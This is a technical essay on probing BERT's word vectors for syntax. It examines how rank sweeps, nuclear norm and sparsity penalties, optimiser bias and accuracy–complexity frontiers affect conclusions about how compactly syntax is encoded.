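The effect on UUAS depends on how many other links a link's two words have. If they have four in total, the link is part of four two-edge paths, so with the perfect code the chance of losing it to one of them is at most four times the figure in the table. This bound is about 13 per cent at k = 16, 1.6 per cent at 32 and 0.03 per cent at 64. Longer paths add less, because their ends are usually further apart. At k = 16, the chance that a three-edge distance comes out shorter than a given link on its path is 0.6 per cent.

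A plot of UUAS against k for this imaginary model would rise steeply, reach about 98 per cent at k = 32 and be almost flat from 64 onwards. It would look much like the published sweeps, even though the code fills the whole space and nobody trained the projection.

### What this means for the plateau

Suppose a full-rank probe B recovers trees well. Multiplying it by a random matrix G with 64 rows gives GB, a distance probe of rank 64. If the distances under B separate links from non-links by a wide enough margin, GB recovers almost the same trees. GB is one of the probes that a sweep could find when it trains a 64-row probe, so the trained probe should be at least about as good as GB unless training goes wrong.

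An accurate full-rank probe therefore implies that an almost equally accurate low-rank probe exists, however many directions the model uses to encode syntax. The curve flattens by rank 64 if the model encodes all its trees in the same 64 directions, but it can flatten at about the same rank if the model uses all 1,024. So we can't tell from the observed plateau at ranks 64 to 128 which of these is true.

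The argument is weaker for distance correlation. At k = 64, a random projection changes each squared distance by about 18 per cent (√(2/64)), whatever its length. That rarely confuses a distance of 1 with a distance of 2, but it often confuses 9 with 10. The second kind of error lowers distance correlation without affecting UUAS. If syntax is spread out, distance correlation should keep improving at ranks where UUAS has stopped.

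There are two reasons not to take the reference curve as a prediction for BERT. The first is that real codes are noisy. Coenen and colleagues applied the 2019 probe to BERT-large and measured the average squared length of links for each grammatical relation. In a perfect code every average would be 1, but theirs ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5. Where the average is above 2, a modest random error could be enough to lose links. The blurred code in the table gives some idea of the effect. Its error rate is still 2 per cent at k = 64, and errors become rare only at k = 128.

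The second is that trained maps do better than random ones. Training can keep the directions that matter most for the trees, drop those that mostly carry something else, and then adjust the stretch factors. The plateau therefore starts at a lower rank than it would with a random map, although noise pushes it back up. The net effect in a real model has to be measured.

A direct test would be to multiply a trained full-rank probe by random matrices of various ranks and score the resulting probes on held-out sentences without further training. Averaging the scores over several random matrices at each rank would give a curve to plot next to an ordinary trained sweep. The random curve depends only on the distances between words of the same sentence, so it is the same for a compact code as for a spread-out one with equal distances. If the trained curve stays close to it, the plateau gives no evidence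 about compactness. If the trained probes reach their best score at a much lower rank than the random ones, some directions must be more useful than others, which would favour a compact code.

Coenen and colleagues ran a related comparison on word senses, such as "bark" as the noise of a dog or the skin of a tree. They trained linear maps on BERT-base to bring uses of a word with the same sense closer together, and compared them with random matrices of the same shape. These are the percentages of test words for which they identified the right sense:

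| Dimensions | 768 | 256 | 128 | 64 | 32 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained map | 71.3 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 70.2 | 68.0 | 65.3 |
| Random map | 70.7 | 69.9 | 69.6 | 68.0 | 64.6 | 61.0 |

Always guessing a word's most frequent sense scores 64.8. The random maps lose only 2.7 points between 768 dimensions and 64, but that is just under half of their full-width advantage over this baseline. The trained map keeps 83 per cent of its advantage at 64 dimensions. Its scores are flat down to 128 dimensions, while the random maps' scores are already falling. For word senses, then, training finds better directions than chance, which fits Coenen and colleagues' suggestion that sense information may occupy a lower-dimensional space.

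The result may not carry over to syntax. Telling word senses apart is a different task from rebuilding a tree, and the random matrices acted on BERT's raw vectors instead of the output of a trained full-rank probe. Raw vectors contain a lot of information unrelated to word senses, and a random matrix keeps it all. The test for syntax would avoid this by training the full-rank probe first.

Short sentences offer another check, because a ten-word sentence needs only nine dimensions for an exact fit. If a sweep on ten-word sentences flattened at around 9, a spread-out code would be hard to defend, since no nine directions could preserve the trees of sentences that all use different directions. A plateau at 32 or more would be harder to interpret, because even a compact code may put different short sentences in different parts of its subspace.

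### The count depends on the geometry

All these numbers assume Euclidean distances, as in ordinary flat space. Trees fit much more easily in hyperbolic space, which is curved, because the room available grows exponentially with distance from the centre. The number of words in a steadily branching tree grows exponentially with depth in the same way. If the links are long enough, any tree can be drawn in the hyperbolic plane, with two dimensions instead of n − 1, so that plain distances are very nearly proportional to path distances.

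Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021) built a probe on this idea in *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*. Their Poincaré probe maps BERT's vectors linearly to k numbers, maps the result into a hyperbolic ball and measures distances there. With k = 64 it reached a UUAS of 83.7 on layer 7 of BERT-base, compared with 79.8 for the full-rank Euclidean probe of 2019. On ELMo's context-free vectors it scored 25.8, against 26.8 for the Euclidean probe, which suggests that the curved space doesn't let the probe produce trees that the vectors don't encode.

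Chen and colleagues also ran a rank sweep on the same layer. The Poincaré probe was especially far ahead at low ranks, but it too stopped improving at about 64. They suggest there may be an "intrinsic syntactic subspace" of about that size, and leave the question to future work.

The advantage at low ranks shows that the number of dimensions needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on BERT alone, since both probes used the same vectors. The shared plateau is weaker evidence for an intrinsic subspace than it looks, because both probes used squared distances to fit the same trees.

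Squaring the distances removes some of hyperbolic space's advantage. In a star, for example, one word is linked to all the others. With squared hyperbolic distances and the standard curvature that Chen and colleagues use, fitting a star exactly requires an angle of about 82 degrees between every two links, compared with 90 in flat space. Vectors at equal angles of 82 degrees still need one dimension each, so the star needs as many dimensions as in flat space. It is therefore not surprising that the curved probe helps at low ranks without moving the plateau.

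The kernel probes of White and colleagues complicate the count in a different way. A kernel gives the distances that would result from first sending the vectors through a non-linear map into a larger space, without computing that map. Their most successful version, the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, replaces the probe's squared distance with

2 − 2 exp(−‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² / 2σ²)

Here σ sets the scale. The larger space has infinitely many dimensions, but the probe has no more parameters than the linear one. The probe raised UUAS from 58.0 to 62.8 in English and from 48.5 to 57.0 in Tamil. White and colleagues concluded that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax non-linearly.

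The formula gives a reason to doubt this. The new distance grows whenever ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ grows, so for a given B it puts all pairs of words in the same order as the linear probe does. The minimum spanning tree depends only on that order, so a linear probe with the RBF probe's learned B would have the same UUAS, 62.8 in English. The improvement must come from learning a better B, probably because the upper limit on RBF distances lets the loss concentrate on close words.

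The ordinary probe could also have used the linear map behind the 62.8, but training with the usual loss produced one that scored almost five points lower. A plateau in UUAS in a rank sweep may therefore reflect the best map that training with that loss can reach at each rank, even though better maps of the same rank exist. The RBF probe's dimension is either the rank of B or infinite, depending on which space one counts, but the recovered tree is the same.

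## Nuclear norm and sparsity penalties on the distance probe

A rank sweep fixes the number of directions before training. Researchers can instead let the probe use every direction and add a penalty on the size of the matrix B to the loss, so that a direction remains only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. Raising the penalty in steps gives another curve of accuracy against complexity. The usual penalty is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which often serves as a substitute for rank. However, a probe can have a lower rank than another but a higher nuclear norm, and the number of remaining directions depends on the loss and the training method as well as on the language model.

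### When the nuclear norm approximates rank

Rank is hard to penalise directly. It jumps by one when a singular value goes from zero to 0.001 and doesn't change as the value grows further, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. Recht, Fazel and Parrilo (2008) note in *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization* that finding the lowest-rank matrix that satisfies a set of linear equations is NP-hard in general. Minimising the nuclear norm instead is tractable because the norm is convex, meaning that the norm of the average of two matrices never exceeds the average of their norms.

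For matrices whose largest singular value is at most 1, the nuclear norm is the convex envelope of rank, which is the largest convex function that never exceeds rank. For example, a 1 × 1 matrix in this set is a single number x between −1 and 1. Its rank is 0 at x = 0 and 1 everywhere else, and the largest convex function that fits underneath is |x|, which is the nuclear norm. If the bound on the largest singular value is M instead of 1, the envelope is the nuclear norm divided by M. The envelope gets flatter as M grows, and with no bound it is zero everywhere.

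Suppose one probe has a single nonzero singular value of 10 and another has eight singular values of 1:

| Measure | One value of 10 | Eight values of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1 | 8 |
| Nuclear norm of B | 10 | 8 |
| Nuclear norm of B ÷ largest singular value | 1 | 8 |
| Sum of squared singular values | 100 | 8 |

The first probe has a lower rank but a higher nuclear norm than the second. This doesn't contradict the theorem. A set that contains both matrices needs M = 10, so the envelope is 1 for the first probe and 0.8 for the second. Neither value exceeds the matrix's rank, but 0.8 is a very poor estimate of the second probe's rank of 8. Dividing each nuclear norm by the matrix's own largest singular value gives the correct ranks here, but the ratio isn't convex, and convexity was the reason for using the nuclear norm.

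*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Success of the Nuclear Norm Heuristic* (Recht, Xu and Hassibi, 2008) gives a condition under which, among all matrices that satisfy a set of linear equations, the one with the smallest nuclear norm also has the lowest rank. The condition concerns the changes that can be made to a matrix while still satisfying the equations. When it fails, they construct a case in which a higher-rank matrix satisfies the same equations with a smaller norm. They prove that the condition very probably holds if the equations are random and there are enough of them. This guarantee doesn't apply to a distance probe, because its equations come from the language model's word vectors, which are far from random.

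### The norm of B and the norm of A

The singular values of the metric matrix A = BᵀB are the squares of those of B, so the nuclear norm of A is the sum of the squared singular values of B. This equals the sum of the squared entries of B. In the four-word example, B has singular values 1 and 0.5, so the nuclear norm is 1.5 for B and 1.25 for A.

Weight decay adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the training loss. Applied to B, it is a nuclear-norm penalty on A, so a researcher who uses it as a routine precaution against overfitting also pushes the probe towards low rank. White and colleagues use the same penalty deliberately, writing it as the trace of A (the sum of its diagonal entries). They also use a second penalty, the sum of the squared entries of A, which equals the sum of the fourth powers of B's singular values.

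These penalties favour different probes. A direction with singular value s contributes to the squared distance in proportion to s². If four directions carry the same information equally strongly, the probe can read one of them with s = 1 or all four with s = 0.5, and the predicted distances are the same because 4 × 0.5² = 1.

| Penalty | One direction | Four directions |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm of B | 1 | 2 |
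| Nuclear norm of A (weight decay on B) | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of squared entries of A | 1 | 0.25 |

When several directions are equally good, the nuclear norm of B favours using only one, weight decay is neutral, and the last penalty favours spreading the weight across them. Weight decay still removes directions that reduce the probe's error by less than they add to the penalty.

Penalizing the trace of A keeps the training problem convex in A, because the predicted distances are linear in A, which makes the absolute errors convex, and the trace is also linear. If B is square, every local minimum over A is therefore global. The problem is not convex in B. For a single pair of words at distance 1, whose vectors differ by 1 in one coordinate, the error is |1 − b²|, which is 0 at b = 1 and b = −1 but 1 at b = 0.

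The two norms are easy to confuse. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) uses the nuclear norm to plot frontiers for tagging probes, and at one point equates its square with the sum of squared weights. For the matrix with eight singular values of 1, the squared nuclear norm is 64 and the sum of squared weights is 8.

### Rescaling the word vectors

If every word vector doubles in length, B has to halve to keep the distances, and so the probe's predictions, the same. The nuclear norm of B then halves and that of A falls to a quarter, while the rank doesn't change. In the four-word example, the norms would become 0.75 for B and 0.31 for A. Recht, Fazel and Parrilo point out that, in general, the nuclear norm of a matrix depends on how one measures lengths in the spaces it connects, but its rank does not.

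We therefore can't compare two language models, or two layers of one model, by the norms of their probes unless their vectors are on a common scale. One option is to divide each set of vectors by the typical distance between two words of the same sentence. The scale of the vectors also affects the strength of the penalty. If the vectors are twice as long, the same predictions need only half the nuclear norm of B, so the same penalty coefficient has half the effect.

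Even when vectors have a common overall scale, they can vary more along some directions than others. If words differ by about 10 along a direction, a singular value of 0.1 turns that difference into a distance of 1. If they differ by only 0.1, the singular value must be 10. A probe that uses only one of these directions has rank 1 in either case, but its nuclear norm is 0.1 in the first and 10 in the second. Unlike rank, the nuclear norm therefore penalizes a probe more for using directions in which the vectors vary little.

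This extra penalty is arguably reasonable because information in a faint direction is less robust to noise. A singular value of 10 also multiplies any noise in that direction by 10, and the noise's effect on the squared distance by up to 100. But the next layer of the language model may also have large weights, and could then use the faint direction easily. Whitening the vectors, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the extra penalty. The norm of a probe trained on whitened vectors is a different measure of complexity, and may rank the same two models differently.

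### A rotation followed by a scaling vector

The orthogonal probe keeps the stretch factors of B separate from its rotation, which makes the nuclear norm simple to penalise. In *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, Limisiewicz and Mareček write B as UDVᵀ, where U and V are the two rotations and D has the stretch factors on its diagonal. The output rotation U drops out of the distance:

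‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² = ‖d ⊙ Vᵀ(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Here d is the scaling vector, which holds the diagonal of D, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The probe learns V and d instead of B. For vectors of 1,024 numbers, V has 523,776 degrees of freedom and d has 1,024. The total of 524,800 equals the number of free entries in the symmetric matrix A, so the probe can express the same distances as a square B.

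The sparsity penalty is λ times the L1 norm of d, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. If V is an exact rotation, those absolute values are the singular values of B, and the penalty is λ times the nuclear norm of B. Training the probe at several values of λ is therefore a penalty sweep for an ordinary distance probe.

A second penalty, the orthogonality penalty, keeps V close to a rotation but doesn't force it to be exactly one. The closeness matters because doubling V and halving d would halve the L1 penalty without changing any distance. To prevent this, Limisiewicz and Mareček add the L1 penalty only once the orthogonality penalty has dropped below 1.5. Spread evenly over 1,024 directions, a penalty of 1.5 corresponds to a stretching error of about 1 per cent in each.

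Combining squared distances with an L1 penalty gives their probe another weakness. Raising an entry of d from 0 to a small value s changes the distances in proportion to s², but adds λs to the penalty. For small enough s, the added penalty always exceeds the benefit, however useful the direction would be at a larger s. Once an entry reaches zero, it therefore tends to stay there unless V rotates a useful direction into one of the entries still in use. The number of directions the probe keeps may then depend on the course of training. A convex search over A with a trace penalty would avoid this.

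### Results on BERT-large

Limisiewicz and Mareček trained the probe on each of BERT-large's 24 layers, using the English Web Treebank. They had four kinds of target, each with a distance and a depth version:

- dependency trees
- lexical trees, in which WordNet, a database of word meanings, places specific nouns and verbs under more general ones
- positions, where distance is the number of places between two words and depth is a word's place in the sentence
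- random trees, which they scored on the training sentences to measure memorisation (the other targets were scored on new sentences)

The table gives the number of directions with the Spearman correlation in brackets, taking the best result across layers.

| Target | No penalty | λ = 0.005 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency distance | 189 (0.842) | 76 (0.835) | 21 (0.784) | 14 (0.746) |
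| Dependency depth | 137 (0.858) | 26 (0.856) | 2 (0.832) | 1 (0.822) |
| Lexical distance | 263 (0.805) | 92 (0.792) | 60 (0.756) | 52 (0.737) |
| Lexical depth | 19 (0.884) | 19 (0.875) | 11 (0.852) | 10 (0.836) |
| Position distance | 98 (0.979) | 38 (0.978) | 14 (0.975) | 11 (0.970) |
| Position depth | 20 (0.983) | 11 (0.982) | 6 (0.981) | 3 (0.981) |
| Random-tree distance | 399 (0.222) | 116 (0.208) | 20 (0.163) | 13 (0.155) |
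| Random-tree depth | 259 (0.128) | 6 (0.037) | 1 (0.011) | 1 (0.010) |

Even without an L1 penalty, the dependency-distance probe uses only 189 of its 1,024 directions, and it does about as well as an ordinary distance probe, which scored 0.843. The 189 directions are those whose entries in d are at least 10⁻⁴. The exact cut-off hardly matters, because most of the other entries ended up between 10⁻⁴⁰ and 10⁻³⁰.

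The weakest penalty removes more than half of the 189 directions and lowers the correlation by only 0.007. Stronger penalties lower it more, by 0.058 at 21 directions and 0.096 at 14. With a tolerance of 0.01, the saturation point is 76 directions, within the range of 64 to 128 where UUAS levelled off in the rank sweeps. Those sweeps did not settle whether distance correlation keeps rising after UUAS levels off. In this sweep, it rises slightly beyond 76 directions.

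The figures for the stronger penalties probably understate how well a probe with so few directions can perform. The penalty shrinks the useful entries of d along with the useless ones, and it keeps shrinking them after the set of directions has stopped changing. An unpenalised probe with 21 rows can reach a training loss at least as low as the penalised probe with 21 directions, and might well exceed 0.784. Retraining the surviving directions without the penalty would separate the effect of shrinkage from the effect of having fewer directions.

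Limisiewicz and Mareček also removed directions at random from the unpenalised probe. The dependency-distance correlation averaged 0.800 without a random quarter of the 189 directions and 0.741 without a random half. About 95 randomly chosen directions thus did no better than the 14 that survived the strongest penalty. This suggests that some directions matter much more than others, which favours a compact code over one spread evenly across the space. The procedure differs from the random-projection test described earlier because it deletes directions completely, whereas a random projection mixes all 189 and keeps a little of each. The comparison with the penalised probe is also uneven, because that probe could adjust its remaining directions.

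The result is most striking for dependency depth, where a single direction gives a correlation of 0.822, compared with 0.858 for 137 directions. Depth is one number per word, so one direction can be enough in principle, but a code that used different directions for different sentences could not produce this result. The sweep is therefore fairly good evidence of a compact code for depth, or at least for whatever property of words accounts for the 0.822.

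The number of directions a probe keeps also depends on the training set-up. When Limisiewicz and Mareček trained all eight targets together with one shared rotation, the dependency-distance probe on layer 16 kept 126 directions instead of 189, and its correlation was 0.832. BERT-large was the same in both set-ups, so a third of the original 189 directions can't have been necessary for a correlation above 0.83.

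### Word position and the effect of the loss

Word position shows most clearly that the number of directions a probe keeps doesn't measure the information in the vectors. Positions form a line, so one direction is enough to rank every pair of words correctly by distance. If position increased evenly along one direction of BERT's space, a probe using only that direction would have a correlation of 1, but the unpenalised probe keeps 98 directions.

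The reason is that the loss compares squared distances with the number of places between words. Three consecutive words at 0, 1 and 2 on a line have squared distances of 1, 1 and 4, but the targets are 1, 1 and 2. The order is right and the last value is wrong. A sentence is a chain for this purpose, and by the n − 1 bound an exact fit to a 50-word chain takes 49 dimensions. The extra directions bend the line so that squared distances grow more slowly. They reduce the loss while adding almost nothing to the correlation, which is why the penalty can cut the count from 98 to 11 at a cost of only 0.009. (In an exactly fitted 50-word chain, the best 11 dimensions hold about 95 per cent of the summed squared distances.)

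If the loss used plain distances instead of squared ones, the evenly spaced line would fit exactly, and the count would drop from dozens of directions to one without any change in BERT. The probe for dependency distances uses the same squared distances, so some of its 189 directions improve the numerical fit and others help to distinguish one tree from another. We can't tell from the count alone how many there are of each.

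### Random trees

The distance probe uses 399 directions for random trees, more than for any other target, but reaches a correlation of only 0.222 on its training sentences. Limisiewicz and Mareček attribute the high count to memorisation, which needs a lot of capacity. A high count doesn't necessarily indicate rich structure in the model, because BERT can't encode randomly generated trees.

Much of the 0.222 probably isn't due to memorisation. Under the strongest penalty the probe still scores 0.155 with 13 directions, and a probe with a scaling vector but no rotation scores 0.149. The second probe has only 1,024 adjustable numbers, so it could hardly memorise thousands of trees. For random-tree depth, the corresponding scores are only 0.010 and 0.008. Limisiewicz and Mareček suggest that the distance probe learns general properties of trees, for instance that two neighbours of the same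 word must be 2 apart.

A simpler explanation is that the score counts each word's distance to itself. That distance is zero in both the tree and the prediction, so the probe always ranks one item correctly. If the other predictions in an n-word sentence are noise, the expected Spearman correlation is 3/(n + 1) when there are no ties. Averaged over lengths from 5 to 50, this is 0.146, very close to the scores of the two weak probes. Counting self-distances would also explain why depth has no such floor, since a word's depth involves no comparison with itself. If this is right, memorisation accounts for only about 0.07 of the 0.222, and the correlations for real trees also have a floor of about 0.15.

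### Low-rank bias without a penalty

Hewitt and Manning's loss has no penalty term and their main probes use a square B, but training can still favour low rank. In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) studied gradient descent on a matrix written as X = UUᵀ, the same form as A = BᵀB with U = Bᵀ. In one experiment, they tried to recover a 50 × 50 matrix of rank 2 from 300 linear measurements. A symmetric matrix of that size has 1,275 free entries, so infinitely many matrices fit the measurements perfectly. Gradient descent on a square U came close to the true matrix if it started near zero and took small steps, while gradient descent on the entries of X did not.

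They conjectured that, as the step size and starting point approach zero, gradient descent on U finds the perfect fit with the smallest nuclear norm. They proved this for measurement matrices that commute, meaning the order of multiplication doesn't matter. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) extends the theorem to products of more than two matrices. Singh (2026) notes in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that gradient descent doesn't always end at the solution with the smallest norm, so the conjecture isn't a complete description.

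The bias arises because the loss depends on B only through BᵀB, which makes the gradient for a direction proportional to its current singular value. Each singular value therefore grows by a percentage at each step. If two of them start at 0.001 and grow by 10 and 5 per cent per step, after 72 steps the first has reached 0.96 and the second only 0.03. If training ends about then, the result is close to rank 1 even though nothing limited the rank. If both start at 0.5 instead, the first reaches 0.97 after seven steps and the second 0.70, so most of the bias has gone. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) also stresses that a small starting point is important.

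There are reasons to doubt that an ordinary distance probe has this bias in full. The theory describes a choice among perfect fits, but a distance probe usually has no perfect fit. The English Web Treebank has 12,543 training sentences, which at 16 words each would give about 1.5 million word pairs, nearly three times the number of free entries in A for BERT-large. With that much data, the slow growth of the weaker directions affects the result mainly if training stops before they have caught up.

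The starting point may not be small either, even if its entries are close to zero. If the entries of a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix are independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.03, its largest singular value is about 1.9.

The most serious doubt concerns Limisiewicz and Mareček's use of Adam to train their probes. Adam is a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. This gives weak entries relatively large steps, which undermines the head start of the strong directions. Singh compared optimisers on recovering a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from too few measurements, using effective rank to measure how widely the singular values were spread. The average effective rank was 14.5 for Adam's solutions and 5.4 for those of a version of Adam with a single shared step size. The errors in the recovered matrix were 0.570 and 0.201, respectively. On real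 image data, Adam did not reach gradient descent's solution even when its step size was reduced by several orders of magnitude.

Singh also shows that Adam's result depends on the coordinates of the factors. If two copies of a distance probe initially differed only by a rotation of the output, they would stay equivalent under gradient descent, but under Adam they would generally end with different matrices A. The singular values of a square B trained with Adam therefore depend partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

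The orthogonal probe differs because each direction has its own entry in d. In the version of Gunasekar and colleagues' theorem for this case, each unknown is the square of a parameter, and gradient descent from a tiny starting point finds the perfect fit with the smallest L1 norm, which tends to have many zeros. For a fixed rotation, the unknowns are the squares of the entries of d. Adam may preserve this kind of sparsity better than it preserves low rank. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) reports that Adam's tendency toward sparse solutions helped it in networks built from separate scaling factors, but that it did worse than plain stochastic gradient descent at factoring full matrices with noisy labels.

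*Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (Sabanayagam and Lucey, 2026) may explain why so many entries of d fall almost to zero. It analyses an idealised matrix factorisation in which each singular value evolves independently. Under gradient descent, weak directions start growing late, and useless ones shrink slowly towards zero without reaching it. While gradients are large, a simplified Adam takes steps of nearly constant size, which drive a useless direction to zero in finite time. Once the gradients are tiny, it slows down like gradient descent. The distance probe has a different loss, so this is only a likely mechanism.

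The figure of 189 may therefore be due as much to the scaling vector as to BERT-large. An ordinary square B trained on the same vectors could have a much longer tail of small singular values.

This affects how we read the high-rank end of a rank sweep. If training biases a full-rank probe towards few directions, then it and a 128-row probe use similar numbers of directions, and the curve will be flat there even if the remaining directions contain more syntax. If training has no such bias, comparing the two probes is more informative.

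## Accuracy–complexity frontiers and what they rank

A rank sweep or a penalty sweep produces a set of probes, each with an accuracy and a complexity. The best of these probes form an accuracy–complexity frontier, and researchers have used such frontiers to decide which language model's vectors encode more linguistic information. However, changing the complexity measure or the endpoint of the complexity axis can reverse the order of the models. Most of the evidence comes from probes that label words, and it only partly applies to distance probes.

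### Dominated probes and the frontier

One probe dominates another if it is at least as accurate and at least as simple, and strictly better in one of the two respects. A probe that no other probe dominates is Pareto optimal, and the Pareto frontier is the set of all such probes. In the invented rank sweep described earlier, the probe with 1,024 rows had a UUAS of 81.4 and the one with 512 rows had 81.6, so the smaller probe dominates the larger. Every other probe in that sweep is on the frontier, including the 512-row probe, which has twice as many rows as the next smaller one but a UUAS only 0.1 points higher.

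Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, distinguish this from a stronger condition, under which the winner must be strictly better in both respects. Pimentel and colleagues use the stronger condition in *Pareto Probing*, the 2020 paper that brought frontiers to this field. They call a probe optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. By that definition, every probe on a perfectly flat accuracy plateau is optimal, however many useless dimensions it has.

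A frontier never falls as complexity grows, because overfitted probes drop out of it. The AST-Probe's bell-shaped curves would become a rise followed by a flat line. A plateau in a frontier therefore doesn't show that extra dimensions are harmless, whereas a plateau in a sweep does. Frontiers also share the bias towards lucky runs described earlier, which grows with the number of probes. With the same spread of scores but 50 equally good probes instead of four, the best score would on average be about 0.7 points too high.

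### Hypervolume and the end of the axis

The usual way to reduce a frontier to one number is to compute its hypervolume, which is an area when there are two objectives. This area is the sum, over each complexity up to some cut-off, of the best accuracy that any probe of that complexity or less achieves. Dividing by the cut-off gives an average accuracy between 0 and 1.

Suppose there are two probes for each of two models. Model X scores 0.70 at rank 8 and 0.76 at rank 64, while model Y scores 0.50 at rank 8 and 0.84 at rank 64. With a cut-off of 128, the area for X is 56 × 0.70 + 64 × 0.76 = 87.84, and dividing by 128 gives 0.69. These are the results for several cut-offs:

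| Cut-off | 64 | 128 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Model Y | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.81 |

X ranks above Y if the axis ends before rank 204 and below Y if it ends later, even though the probes are the same. The scale of the axis matters too. Rank sweeps usually double k at each step, which suggests a logarithmic axis. On a logarithmic axis starting at rank 1, X stays ahead even with a cut-off of 1,024 (0.51 against 0.49).

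*How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) gives a similar example from outside linguistics, in which a set of two extreme solutions scores 11 and a set of four balanced ones scores 19. With a different reference point, the equivalent of the cut-off, the extreme set scores 96 and the balanced set 94. The paper reports that the field has no agreed rule for placing this point. The choice affects the ranking only if the frontiers cross, because a model whose frontier is higher at every complexity has the larger hypervolume wherever the axis ends.

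For rank sweeps, the hypervolume adds almost nothing to the best UUAS if the axis is linear and runs to the full width of the vectors. The invented sweep has a hypervolume of 0.804 at a cut-off of 1,024, barely below its best UUAS of 0.816, because more than 90 per cent of the axis lies beyond rank 64. The nuclear norm has no natural maximum, so its cut-off has to be chosen. Pimentel and colleagues used 400 for their hypervolumes, and they recommend showing the curves next to the numbers.

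### Why plot both accuracy and complexity?

Pimentel and colleagues object to choosing a probe by accuracy alone. Their earlier work showed that, under a weak assumption, contextual vectors contain as much information about a linguistic task as the sentence itself. A powerful enough probe could then do equally well with any such vectors, and its accuracy would reflect the sentence instead of the model.

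Choosing by simplicity alone also fails because the simplest probes can favor vectors that contain no linguistic information beyond the word's identity. A one-hot vector is of this kind. It has one entry for every word in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the word in question and 0 everywhere else. Pimentel and colleagues found that the simplest probes were more accurate with one-hot vectors than with BERT's. They criticize the 2019 rank experiment for comparing BERT with ELMo at every rank but leaving out this baseline.

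The complaint is fair, although a one-hot baseline would probably do badly with a distance probe. The probe would put "dogs" and "chase" at the same distance in every sentence, whether or not one depends on the other. Hewitt and Manning tested context-free vectors at full rank, and these recovered far fewer edges than the left-to-right chain. A one-hot probe could do somewhat better by memorising frequent pairs of words. It is unlikely to come near BERT's score at ranks of 64 or more, but it might be competitive at very low ranks.

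### Part-of-speech labelling and word identity

The main experiments in *Pareto Probing* cover two labelling tasks in Basque, English, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish. In part-of-speech labelling, the probe classifies a word as a noun, a verb and so on. In dependency arc labelling, it classifies the relation between two words that are already linked in the tree. For every combination of language, task and type of vector, Pimentel and colleagues trained 100 linear probes, 50 with a nuclear-norm penalty of varying strength and 50 with a limit on rank.

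They compared multilingual BERT with one-hot vectors, a fixed random vector for each word, and fastText, which builds a word's vector from pieces of its spelling and ignores its context. For English they added ALBERT and RoBERTa, two relatives of BERT.

In plots of part-of-speech accuracy against the nuclear norm, either one-hot or fastText vectors beat BERT at every complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. One-hot vectors alone did not, since their hypervolumes in the three languages were 0.84, 0.84 and 0.81, slightly below BERT's 0.85, 0.86 and 0.84. In English, one-hot vectors were best for simple probes and ALBERT for complex ones.

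Word identity alone is enough to predict most part-of-speech tags, because most words nearly always have the same one. Pimentel and colleagues built a lookup table that gives each word its most common tag from the training data, and gives unknown words the most common tag overall. It was right 86 per cent of the time in Basque and English, 87 in Finnish, 83 in Turkish and 72 in Marathi. For arc labelling, a similar table scored between 58 and 68 per cent.

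A probe on one-hot vectors can store the lookup table with a rank of only 2. The tags are placed at different angles around a circle, and each word gets two numbers that point to its most common tag, so the highest-scoring tag is always the one in the table. With 17 tags, a probe that scored 0.86 from rank 2 upwards would have a hypervolume of 0.76, which matches the figure Pimentel and colleagues report for one-hot vectors in English with rank on the axis.

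This makes one-hot probes look simpler than they are, because rank counts directions, not the parameters each direction takes. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, the rank-2 probe has 40,000 parameters for the words alone, while a rank-2 probe on BERT's 768-dimensional vectors has about 1,500. For a similar reason, Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021), in *Does My Representation Capture X?*, advise researchers to compare vectors of the same size where possible. Their paper presents Probe-Ably, a tool that trains probes over a range of complexities and plots accuracy against the nuclear norm for linear probes or the number of parameters for neural networks.

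The nuclear norm favors one-hot vectors even more in *Pareto Probing*. With one-hot input, training adjusts a vector for each word along with the probe, while all the other vectors stay fixed. The published penalty applies only to the probe's matrix, so training can lengthen the word vectors and shrink the matrix, which lowers the norm without changing any prediction. Random vectors also identify each training word but can't be rescaled this way, and their English hypervolume is only 0.63, compared with 0.85 for one-hot vectors. This rescaling probably explains some of the success of one-hot vectors among "simple" probes.

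### One task, three complexity measures

The appendix to *Pareto Probing* gives hypervolumes for the same labelling tasks under several complexity measures. The table shows the results for part-of-speech labelling, with BERT's hypervolume first and fastText's second. In the last row, the probes are neural networks with up to five hidden layers, and complexity is their accuracy at memorising shuffled labels.

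| Complexity measure | Basque | English | Finnish | Marathi | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.91 / 0.87 | 0.86 / 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.84 / 0.88 |
| Rank | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.75 / 0.76 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.79 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.50 / 0.57 | 0.67 / 0.69 |

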